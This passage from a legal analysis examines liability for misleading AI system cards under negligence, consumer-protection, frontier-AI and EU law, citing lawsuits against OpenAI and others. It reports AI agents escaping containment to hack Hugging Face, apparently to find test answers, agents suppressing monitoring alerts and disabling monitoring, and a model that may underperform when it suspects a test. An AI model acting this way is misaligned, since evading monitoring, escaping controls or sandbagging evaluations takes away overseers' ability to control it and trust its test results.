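In July 2025, the judge refused to let the defendants appeal early (National Law Review). The defendants settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Character.AI should have warned anybody (The Straits Times, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*). The company has since gone bankrupt (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early victories of this kind may give plaintiffs "false hope".

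OpenAI faces many more suits. A San Francisco court is handling twelve of them together, and five of the eight described in the plaintiffs' original request concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and the strict liability claims could fail if the court agrees, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In one of the cases, the family of Zane Shamblin alleges that OpenAI had both actual and constructive knowledge that the chatbot's humanlike design hid its limitations, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

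Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, makes a similar allegation in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*. He says OpenAI "understood, or should have understood" that people with mental health disabilities were especially likely to become attached to its GPT-4o model. He also alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into a week. Proving this would support a claim that OpenAI tested too little, but he would still have to show that proper testing would have revealed the danger that harmed him.

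Plaintiffs sometimes have to prove that a company knew about one particular user. In three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Curley (2026), *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In November, it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of several suits over the shooting (Mathur-Ashton (2026), *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a shooting in Canada, it denies having a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a dangerous patient (Field (2026), *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

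A woman suing OpenAI over an alleged stalker can argue more directly that the company knew of the danger. She says she reported him and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). If she proves that she reported him earlier, she won't need to argue that OpenAI should have discovered the danger for itself.

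In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued only that the suit overlapped with one in state court, so the judge did not address whether the company should have warned Soelberg (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In one week of October, private plaintiffs filed five complaints against OpenAI and states filed eight (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

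Social media cases offer the plaintiffs some encouragement. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube in June 2026, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed a child regardless of the content she saw. Meta expects to win on appeal. Even if it loses, a claim about a system card would be harder to prove than one about an app's design, because few of the people a chatbot harms will have read its card.

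### Is there a standard of care to breach?

Developers can object that nobody has settled how to evaluate a frontier model. Experts disagree about how much elicitation is enough and what to do when a model detects a possible test. A jury that knows a disaster happened may decide that whichever test the developer left out was the obvious one to run.

A company can be negligent for omitting a precaution even if its industry has no established practice of taking it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the Second Circuit still held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers might argue that radios worked, whereas no method reliably shows whether a model is hiding its abilities. That is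 a good defence for a company that tried a reasonable method and got the wrong answer, but not for one that ignored a worrying result.

The same court later suggested a way to compare the costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that repeating the biology tests with customers' tools would cost $500,000. There is a 20% chance that the new tests would reveal a hidden ability and lead the company to prevent an expected harm of $1 million. The benefit is

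0.20 × $1,000,000 = $200,000,

so the company could reasonably decide not to repeat the tests. If the chance were 60%, the benefit would be $600,000 and the decision would look careless. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, and a developer should get some leeway for that. But it would cost almost nothing to tell readers that the testers had weaker tools.

Courts also often let juries consider a company's internal safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required. Breaking those rules doesn't automatically prove negligence, because if it did, companies would have a reason to write weaker ones. A developer that set a threshold for dangerous biological capabilities will still struggle to persuade a jury that a test run above it was not worth investigating.

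### Negligence in the worked case

The signatories' failure to open the annex left room for argument in a fraud claim, but it is no excuse in negligence. A reasonable person who signs a statement about test results reads the results or asks someone reliable to summarize them. The company could argue that it was reasonable to dismiss one run in five as a fluke, but it would need to show that someone had considered the run and had a reason for dismissing it.

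The signatories knew about the weaker tools, so the only question is whether it was reasonable not to mention them. It may have been if the difference was small. The 18% figure is a harder case. A reasonable developer would probably have looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, as OpenAI did with Astra, and checked whether this affected the scores.

The written objection matters mainly because of what a careful company would have done in response. If the employee wrote only "I don't trust this model", a short conversation might have been a sufficient response. If the employee identified the run above the threshold, a reasonable company would have investigated before it published the card. Under a rule like section 15(b), the reporting period would have started when the objection reached someone who could understand it, even if that person never forwarded it to the signatories.

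Who can sue depends on the harm. A business that chose the model because of its card, and then had to withdraw its own product, could sue under section 552. A victim of a biological weapon made with the model's help would have more trouble proving that a better warning would have prevented the attack, because a warning would not have deterred the attacker. The victim would do better to argue that an accurate card would have led a business customer to restrict access, or that the developer should have built stronger safeguards.

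A victim in the EU could sue under the new Directive without proving what the signatories knew or should have known. If the claim was plausible, the court could order the company to hand over the annex, the transcripts and the objection. The company would then have to disclose all four facts, or the court would presume that its model was defective.

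## Consumer protection law and liability without proof of knowledge

A developer has a defence to fraud if it believed its system card was true, and a defence to negligence if it took reasonable care. Neither defence works against a basic charge of deceiving consumers. Under the main American consumer statutes, a court considers what the audience would understand a statement to mean and whether that meaning is true. The developer's knowledge mostly affects how much it has to pay.

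### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, defined deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company deceives consumers if it makes a claim or leaves something out in a way likely to mislead people acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do about the product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it does not have to prove that anyone was actually misled. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one.

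This definition does not depend on intent. In a 1977 case about Chrysler's fuel-economy advertisements, a federal appeals court said that good faith does not protect an advertiser. In a fraud case, *SuperValu* protects staff who sincerely meant "no meaningful uplift" as an average, but under section 5 what they meant is no defence if reasonable customers would take the phrase to mean that no run had shown a problem.

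The FTC has been more cautious about treating silence as deceptive. International Harvester sold tractors that could spray hot fuel when the driver opened the tank, and it did not warn customers adequately. In 1984 the FTC decided that this failure to warn was not deceptive, because accidents were so rare that customers were right to think the tractors were generally safe. It still found the failure unfair, because the burns were severe and an adequate warning would have cost little. An AI developer that says nothing about a rare but severe danger could be accused of unfairness on the same grounds.

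A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim. The FTC established this rule in 1972, in a case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment. A company can break the rule even if its claim turns out to be true. How much evidence it needs depends on the type of claim, the harm if the claim is wrong, the cost of getting better evidence and what experts would consider sufficient. A company that says tests support its claim must have tests that support it.

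In 2025, the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which had advertised its tool for spotting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing found the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text, and that Workado had trained it to classify academic writing. Workado settled and agreed not to make accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The FTC did not need to prove that anyone at the company knew about the lower figure.

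### When the FTC must prove knowledge

The FTC can order a company to stop a deceptive practice without proving any state of mind, but it usually can't fine the company for a first offence. There are two main exceptions. The FTC can fine a company for breaking a specific FTC rule if the company knew it was breaking the rule, or if the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. It can also fine a company for a practice it has already condemned in a contested case against somebody else, but only if it proves that the company actually knew the practice was unlawful. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 per violation.

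The FTC also has difficulty obtaining refunds. Since the Supreme Court limited its powers in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency must often win an administrative order first and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Courts make individual executives pay only if they knew of the deception, were recklessly indifferent to the truth or deliberately avoided it, so the people who sign a system card have more protection than the company does.

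Private parties can't sue under section 5, so they can only ask the FTC to act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, did so in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), which contrasted OpenAI's promise of "safe and beneficial" AI with the secrecy of its models. The FTC is now investigating the whole industry. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, describes the inquiry as a response to the Hugging Face hack and warns that such investigations can take years. Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack.

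### California's two statutes

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To show that a practice is fraudulent, the state need only prove that it is likely to deceive members of the public, without proving intent, reliance or loss. Because the law also covers "unlawful" practices, the state can treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition.

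The state's false advertising statute, section 17500 of the Business and Professions Code, is narrower. It applies a negligence standard, covering untrue or misleading statements meant to sell something only if the speaker knows, or "by the exercise of reasonable care should" know, that they are untrue or misleading. A developer that tested its model carefully and still got the wrong answer might escape liability under section 17500 but not under the Unfair Competition Law.

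The Attorney General often pleads both statutes because a court can impose penalties under each. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted violations of each statute separately and imposed $1,250 per violation, half the maximum.

In 2004, California voters limited private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to people who have lost money or property. That could be a serious obstacle for the nonprofits that sued OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Anthropic in November 2026. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, they want a court to use the law to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Private claimants also cannot win just by pointing out that a company has no evidence for its claim. The Attorney General, however, can demand the evidence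 behind a factual advertising claim, which gives the state a version of the FTC's rule.

### Is a system card marketing?

Developers may argue that a system card is a technical report, not an advertisement. The distinction also matters under the First Amendment, which gives little protection to misleading commercial speech but considerable protection to debate on public questions.

The leading California case is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Critics had accused Nike of using sweatshops, and it defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 that these could be commercial speech because a business was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without a decision, and the parties settled. System cards fit this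 test fairly well, because companies that sell access to models write them, business customers read them, and most of the claims in them are about the product.

Consumer law can also cover documents that describe scientific work. In 1985 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds published what looked like an opinion piece about a large study of heart disease. The FTC alleged that the piece misrepresented the study's results, and in 1988 it rejected the argument that such a piece could never be commercial speech. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the misleading material included technical instructions for doctors that were packed with the implants.

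The state would have a harder case if only researchers read the card, particularly if most of it describes the model's faults. Its case is much stronger if the developer links to the card from a sales page or sends it to a customer during negotiations. If the developer repeats the card's conclusion in a press release, the argument about the card itself would matter little.

### Texas and a published error rate

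In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. The Texas Attorney General said the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied this and paid no penalty. For five years, the company must either explain what any such figure means and how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about harmful uses that it knows of or could reasonably discover.

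A rate that low takes a lot of evidence to support. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000 and errors occurred independently, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries would be

0.99999ⁿ.

This falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 300,000, so a company would have to check roughly that many summaries and find no severe errors to be reasonably confident that its rate was lower. If it had checked only 5,000 and found none, it might have sincerely believed the claim, but it would have lacked a reasonable basis for it.

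Texas used a consumer statute, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, to protect the hospitals even though they were expert buyers. The Act treats some omissions differently from false claims. One provision covers a failure to disclose information only if the seller knew the information and withheld it to win the sale. In Texas, a developer's knowledge may therefore matter more when a card omits information than when it makes a false claim.

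### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in what Reuters reports is the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. In the July hack, about 700 agents running on experimental models spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

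Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were already escaping, despite its assurance of strict controls and constant oversight. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. "Constant oversight" is a factual claim that a court can compare with OpenAI's monitoring records, though the admission does not prove that the assurance was false.

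The number of incidents could give the state a second argument. The state says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, when it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. These were not 80 successful attacks, but on 16 September OpenAI had published a policy on disclosing incidents in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The state could argue that readers of that promise would assume the public list was close to complete. OpenAI could answer that it was still reviewing the other incidents, and it says it has found none as severe as the Hugging Face hack.

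Bonta's office claims that OpenAI chose "to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times. The office also points out in its complaint that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, CBS News reports. These allegations are mainly about whether OpenAI knew of the danger, not whether it knew the assurance was untrue. The state would have to prove the second for fraud but not for unfair competition.

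The complaint makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Press accounts mention no claim under SB 53 or the false advertising statute. The state could still cite a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. Because its deception claim relies on that law, the state doesn't have to prove even that OpenAI should have known its assurance was misleading.

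Besides a court order and OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, the state wants the return of money gained through unfair competition and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both, the penalties would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If a court instead counted one violation for each of a million users who saw a misleading assurance, the total would be $5 billion. Courts have no fixed method of counting, and a judge would probably reduce a sum like that, but the example shows why the state would want to prove deception as well as poor security.

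To get an order about future conduct, the state also needs to show that the problem may recur. It cites an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, in which an agent in a training run allegedly escaped and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.

Myrow reports that OpenAI objects to being singled out by the suit, denies stonewalling the investigation and says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times. The state describes the company's answers to its subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the exchange of evidence in the case could produce a fuller account of what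 happened, though a settlement might prevent that. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The complaint's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state can lose the fraud count if it cannot prove knowledge and still win on the others.

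The Florida Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint* (2026), treats OpenAI's safety publications as advertising. The first example it quotes from what it describes as a marketing campaign about ChatGPT's safety and reliability is a passage from OpenAI's web page on safety and alignment. The passage says that safety is "core to our mission", which is probably too vague to be false. Florida has a better argument about advertisements that showed people using ChatGPT for tasks such as managing their health care, which it alleges did not mention that the chatbot makes mistakes. Florida also alleges that Altman personally decided which features to release, which helps to connect him to the conduct if the court finds it deceptive.

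In October a bipartisan group of eight states filed separate suits in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They also object to the chatbot's pretence of compassion, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. These suits concern what the product said to its users, so they have less to do with system cards than California's suit does.

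More suits over the Hugging Face hack may follow. A coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI that the company may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to MLex. The coalition also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hack until it could show it had them under control. In August, Alabama subpoenaed the company to find out whether it had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

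### Why states plead knowledge anyway

Bonta and his Florida counterpart, James Uthmeier, both accuse OpenAI of acting knowingly, although their states' consumer statutes do not require proof of knowledge for a court to order a company to stop. They allege knowledge partly because of the money at stake.

| Law | State of mind needed for an order to stop | How knowledge affects penalties |
|---|---|---|
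| FTC Act, section 5 | None | Usually no penalty without actual or implied knowledge, unless the company breaks an earlier order |
| California Unfair Competition Law | None | The judge must consider how wilful the misconduct was |
| California false advertising statute | Knew or should have known | The judge must consider how wilful the misconduct was |
| Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | None | Up to $10,000 per violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive |

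Other claims in the same suit may require knowledge too. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they actually knew of the danger. OpenAI's case differs because Bonta says the company's own testing caused the harm. But if the court follows *ConAgra*, evidence of what OpenAI knew could decide the nuisance claim.

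Pleading knowledge also protects the state if the developer persuades the court that its disclosure was not marketing. A court that treated a system card as part of a public debate might refuse to punish an honest mistake in it, but the First Amendment does not protect deliberate fraud. A judge is also more likely to impose strict supervision on a company that ignored warnings than on one that was taken by surprise. The risk is that pleading knowledge encourages people to judge the case by an accusation the state may fail to prove. If OpenAI showed that its staff believed the assurance, it could appear to have won even though, legally, it had only reduced the penalty.

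### The worked case without the signatories

In the worked case, a state suing over the invented card would not have to prove the signatories' state of mind. If business customers would take "no meaningful uplift" to mean that no run had crossed the threshold, the card is likely to deceive them, whether or not anyone opened the annex. It is also likely to deceive them about the weaker tools if they would assume that the tests reflected the product they were buying.

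The reasonable-basis rule covers the other two facts better than the rules on omissions do. The company says in the card that testing supports its conclusion, so it needs tests that do. An expert would want to know whether the model held back in the 18% of transcripts where it suspected a test, and the basis for the claim is weaker if nobody checked. The employee's objection matters if it identified a flaw in the tests. The signatories' ignorance of both facts is no defense, because the company needs a sound basis for its claim, not just a sincere belief in it.

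Five runs are weak evidence anyway. A model that crossed the threshold 45% of the time would still produce five clean runs in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), and this company had fewer than five clean runs. Each run might contain hundreds of questions, which would make its score more reliable, but the company would still have to show that experts considered five runs enough.

The developer's best defence is probably that the misstatement was not material. Someone choosing a chatbot to write emails may not care whether it could help a stranger make a biological weapon. A hospital or a laboratory supplier might care a great deal, because it could be blamed for what its users did with the model. Consumer law therefore works better when a card misstates a danger to customers than when it misstates a danger to other people.

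## What the frontier AI laws require a developer to have known

Consumer law does little about a system card that misstates a danger to people who never bought the model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about that kind of danger. All three laws ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk but now exempt a developer whose statement was both honest and reasonable. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

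### What SB 53 bans

Section 22757.12(e) of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits any frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its ..." or about its management of that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about how it has implemented its frontier framework or whether it complies.

Both bans apply wherever the developer makes the statement, so an executive could break one in an interview or in a system card. But the bans cover far fewer subjects than consumer law does. A false claim that a chatbot is good for teenagers' mental health, or an inflated accuracy rate, falls outside the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, so a developer accused of hiding its model's help with biology might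 reply that the model only gave information already in textbooks.

Both bans exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Good faith depends on what the speaker honestly believed, and reasonableness depends on what a careful developer would have said in the same position. Suppose a company's head of safety tells reporters that a new model can't help anybody make a virus. She believes this because the model refused ten questions she typed in herself. If she is wrong, the exemption won't protect the company, because a careful developer would not make that claim on that evidence. The directors in *Derry v Peek* escaped liability for fraud because they believed their prospectus, but honest belief alone would not be enough under SB 53.

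The law therefore holds developers to something close to negligence. To prove a violation, the state must show that the statement was materially false or misleading, but not that anyone at the company knew it was. The company's knowledge matters when a court considers the exception, because a developer that has already seen a bad result will find it harder to defend a reassuring statement as reasonable.

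The penalties in section 22757.15 apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under it, so the Attorney General would have to sue under another statute, such as the Unfair Competition Law. Private claimants might try that statute too. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use it to enforce a federal banking law that they could no longer sue under directly. Only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's penalties, but the penalty section does not mention other remedies.

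### The late amendment

Earlier versions of the bill banned misleading statements without an exception for honest mistakes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended on 5 September 2025, lists the addition of this exception among several changes legislators made to answer opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits planned for 2030 and limited most reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted further changes. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*.

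Without the exception, a developer that tested a model carefully and described the results honestly could still have owed a penalty if its claims turned out to be wrong. Developers would then have had a reason to publish as little as the law allowed. But the exception is risky because almost any claim can look reasonable while experts disagree about how to test models. How well the law works will depend on whether courts expect developers to investigate their doubts before making a claim.

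### Who must prove good faith

The statute does not specify who must prove that a statement was honest and reasonable. In California, a party that relies on an exception to a statute normally has to prove that the exception applies. The state Supreme Court followed this rule in *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010), a manufacturer's suit over a lawyer's advertisement. The rule would put the burden on the developer, which also has the emails and test records that show what its staff believed.

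A developer would probably cite section 520 of the state's Evidence Code, which requires a party that accuses someone of wrongdoing to prove it. It could also cite the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which said that under the bill a misleading statement "does not include" an honest and reasonable one. On that view, the Attorney General would have to disprove good faith or reasonableness to show that the statement was misleading. But the Legislature put the exception in a separate paragraph, which makes the ban inapplicable to honest and reasonable statements, and that structure favours the state.

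The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. If a developer dismissed a bad test run and nobody recorded why, whichever side has to prove that the decision was reasonable or unreasonable will probably lose.

### Omissions and redactions

SB 53's ban on misleading statements does not mention omissions. A half-truth is still misleading, so a developer can violate the ban by leaving out a fact that undercuts its claims. A pure omission, which doesn't make any statement misleading, doesn't violate the ban, but it may violate the separate duty to summarize the results of risk assessments.

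The California Legislature set the same maximum penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document", failing to report an incident and failing to follow one's own framework. The good-faith exception applies only to the subdivision on misleading statements, so it covers none of these failures. As a result, a developer that honestly and reasonably misdescribes a test owes no penalty, but one that honestly and reasonably leaves out a required summary does not have the same defence. A court could reduce this disparity by setting a low penalty for the omission, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

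A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer that leaves out a bad result without saying so therefore can't easily defend the omission as a redaction. If it does mark the redaction, the copy it keeps will show investigators what it had in its files when it published.

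### New York's two versions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Under the version she signed, New York Legislature's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, a large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding the documents the section required. Legislators amended the Act in March 2026. The new version, New York Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), drops the words "knowingly" and "omissions" and has the same bans and good-faith exception as SB 53.

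| Conduct by a large developer | As signed | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about catastrophic risk in a required document | Banned | Banned |
| Makes an honest but careless claim about catastrophic risk in a required document | Allowed | Banned |
| Lies about catastrophic risk in an interview, without referring to a required document | Allowed | Banned |
| Knowingly leaves a fact out of a required document, which misleads readers | Banned | Banned if the gap makes a statement about catastrophic risk or the framework misleading |

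Deleting "knowingly", a demanding standard, made the ban stricter. Under the first version, an executive who never looked at the results could argue that she didn't know her statement was false, though a court might have treated deliberate avoidance as knowledge. Under the second version, she would have to argue that not looking was reasonable. Deleting "omissions" probably matters less, because the first version covered only misleading omissions, and most of those are half-truths.

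New York made violations easier for the state to prove when it tightened the ban, but it also lowered the penalties. The New York Legislature's *Violations* (2026) originally set a maximum of $10 million for a first violation of the section. The Legislature now allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, against large developers only. The Act gives private parties no right to sue.

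### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Section 10(f) of the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the good-faith exception and the bans on misleading statements. The penalties match New York's.

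From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with section 10. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must report any material deviation from the section and the reasons for it, assess the developer's internal controls, and sign the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

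The ban on misleading statements is itself in section 10, so the auditor should arguably compare the developer's public claims with its records. A developer that repeats a claim after an auditor has told it the claim is wrong will struggle to prove good faith in its defence. A clean audit would help it show that the claim was reasonable, but only if the auditor saw the relevant evidence.

Illinois also penalizes a large developer for submitting false information in its mandatory annual disclosure statement. The fine is $1,000 for each day the developer fails to correct the information, and the provision doesn't mention state of mind. New York has a similar provision in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The Illinois statement mainly covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, which a company can easily get right, so the Illinois provision is less strict than it sounds.

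### When the reporting period starts

The incident-reporting rules use different standards of knowledge. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In Illinois, the developer has 72 hours after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. New York's Act as signed used nearly the same test.

Suppose engineers read logs on Monday showing that a model disabled the company's monitoring, but managers do not classify this as a critical safety incident until the following week. Under California's wording, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the managers classified it. In Illinois, the reporting period would start on Monday if the logs were clear enough for a reasonable person to recognize what had happened. Neither rule expressly covers logs that nobody read. The consumer product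 rules are stricter, because they treat a company as knowing what a diligent investigation would have found.

According to the Associated Press, California notes in its complaint against OpenAI that the company reported in early October that AI agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Such an event may count as a critical safety incident even if it harms nobody, but only if the model used deception and materially raised catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether those conditions are met, so in California it may have some control over when the reporting period starts.

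### Negligence under the EU AI Act

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes the frontier models. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider must have acted "intentionally or negligently". It can incur a fine for breaking the Act's rules on these models, ignoring a request for information or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €30 billion, that is

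0.03 × €30,000,000,000 = €900,000,000,

which makes the American state penalties look trivial.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Under Article 91, a request for information must specify what the Commission wants and warn the provider about the fines. The provider's lawyers can reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for any mistakes or gaps. Because the fines cover "incomplete" replies, the Commission can compare the reply with the questions and does not have to identify a statement that the missing fact makes misleading.

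A system card counts as information supplied to the Commission if the provider sends it in answer to a request, but not if the provider merely posts it on a public website. Other parts of the Act may apply to misleading documents. Article 53 requires providers to give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking either rule intentionally or negligently.

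The Act does not define "negligently". The best guide is *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same words in data protection law. Berlin's data protection authority had fined Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company, about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data in an archive that did not allow it to delete records it no longer needed. The Court held that a regulator can fine a company only if it proves that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A company meets that test if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not realize that it was breaking the law. The regulator does not have to show that the company's management knew of the breach.

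In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court held that companies could not avoid a fine by showing that their lawyers had wrongly told them their price agreements were legal. It could apply the same rule to a developer whose lawyers approve an incomplete answer to the Commission.

The Commission applied these words to a technical claim in its case against Facebook. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that this matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for supplying incorrect or misleading information, once in the merger notification and again in reply to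 a request.

Facebook said its errors were unintentional, but the Commission concluded that the company had been at least negligent, because its staff knew about the matching and the company knew the question mattered to the investigation. The Commission fined Facebook even though the wrong answers had not changed its decision to approve the merger. A statement about what a company's software can do is much like a statement about what its model can do. If a developer told the Commission that its model could not perform a dangerous task when its own testers had seen the model do it, the Commission would have a strong precedent for a fine.

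### Lying to the federal government

Title 18, section 1001 of the US Code makes it a crime to lie to the federal government about a matter within its jurisdiction, even when not under oath. The lie must be material, meaning it could influence an official decision. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully". The Justice Department accepts that this means the defendant knew both that the statement was false and that the conduct was unlawful. An honest but careless executive therefore commits no crime under this section. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

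The section also covers concealing a material fact by "trick, scheme, or device", but only if the speaker had a duty to disclose it. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal official told ethics officers only part of the truth about a golf trip with a lobbyist. The D.C. Circuit overturned his convictions for concealment because no rule had clearly required him to disclose the rest.

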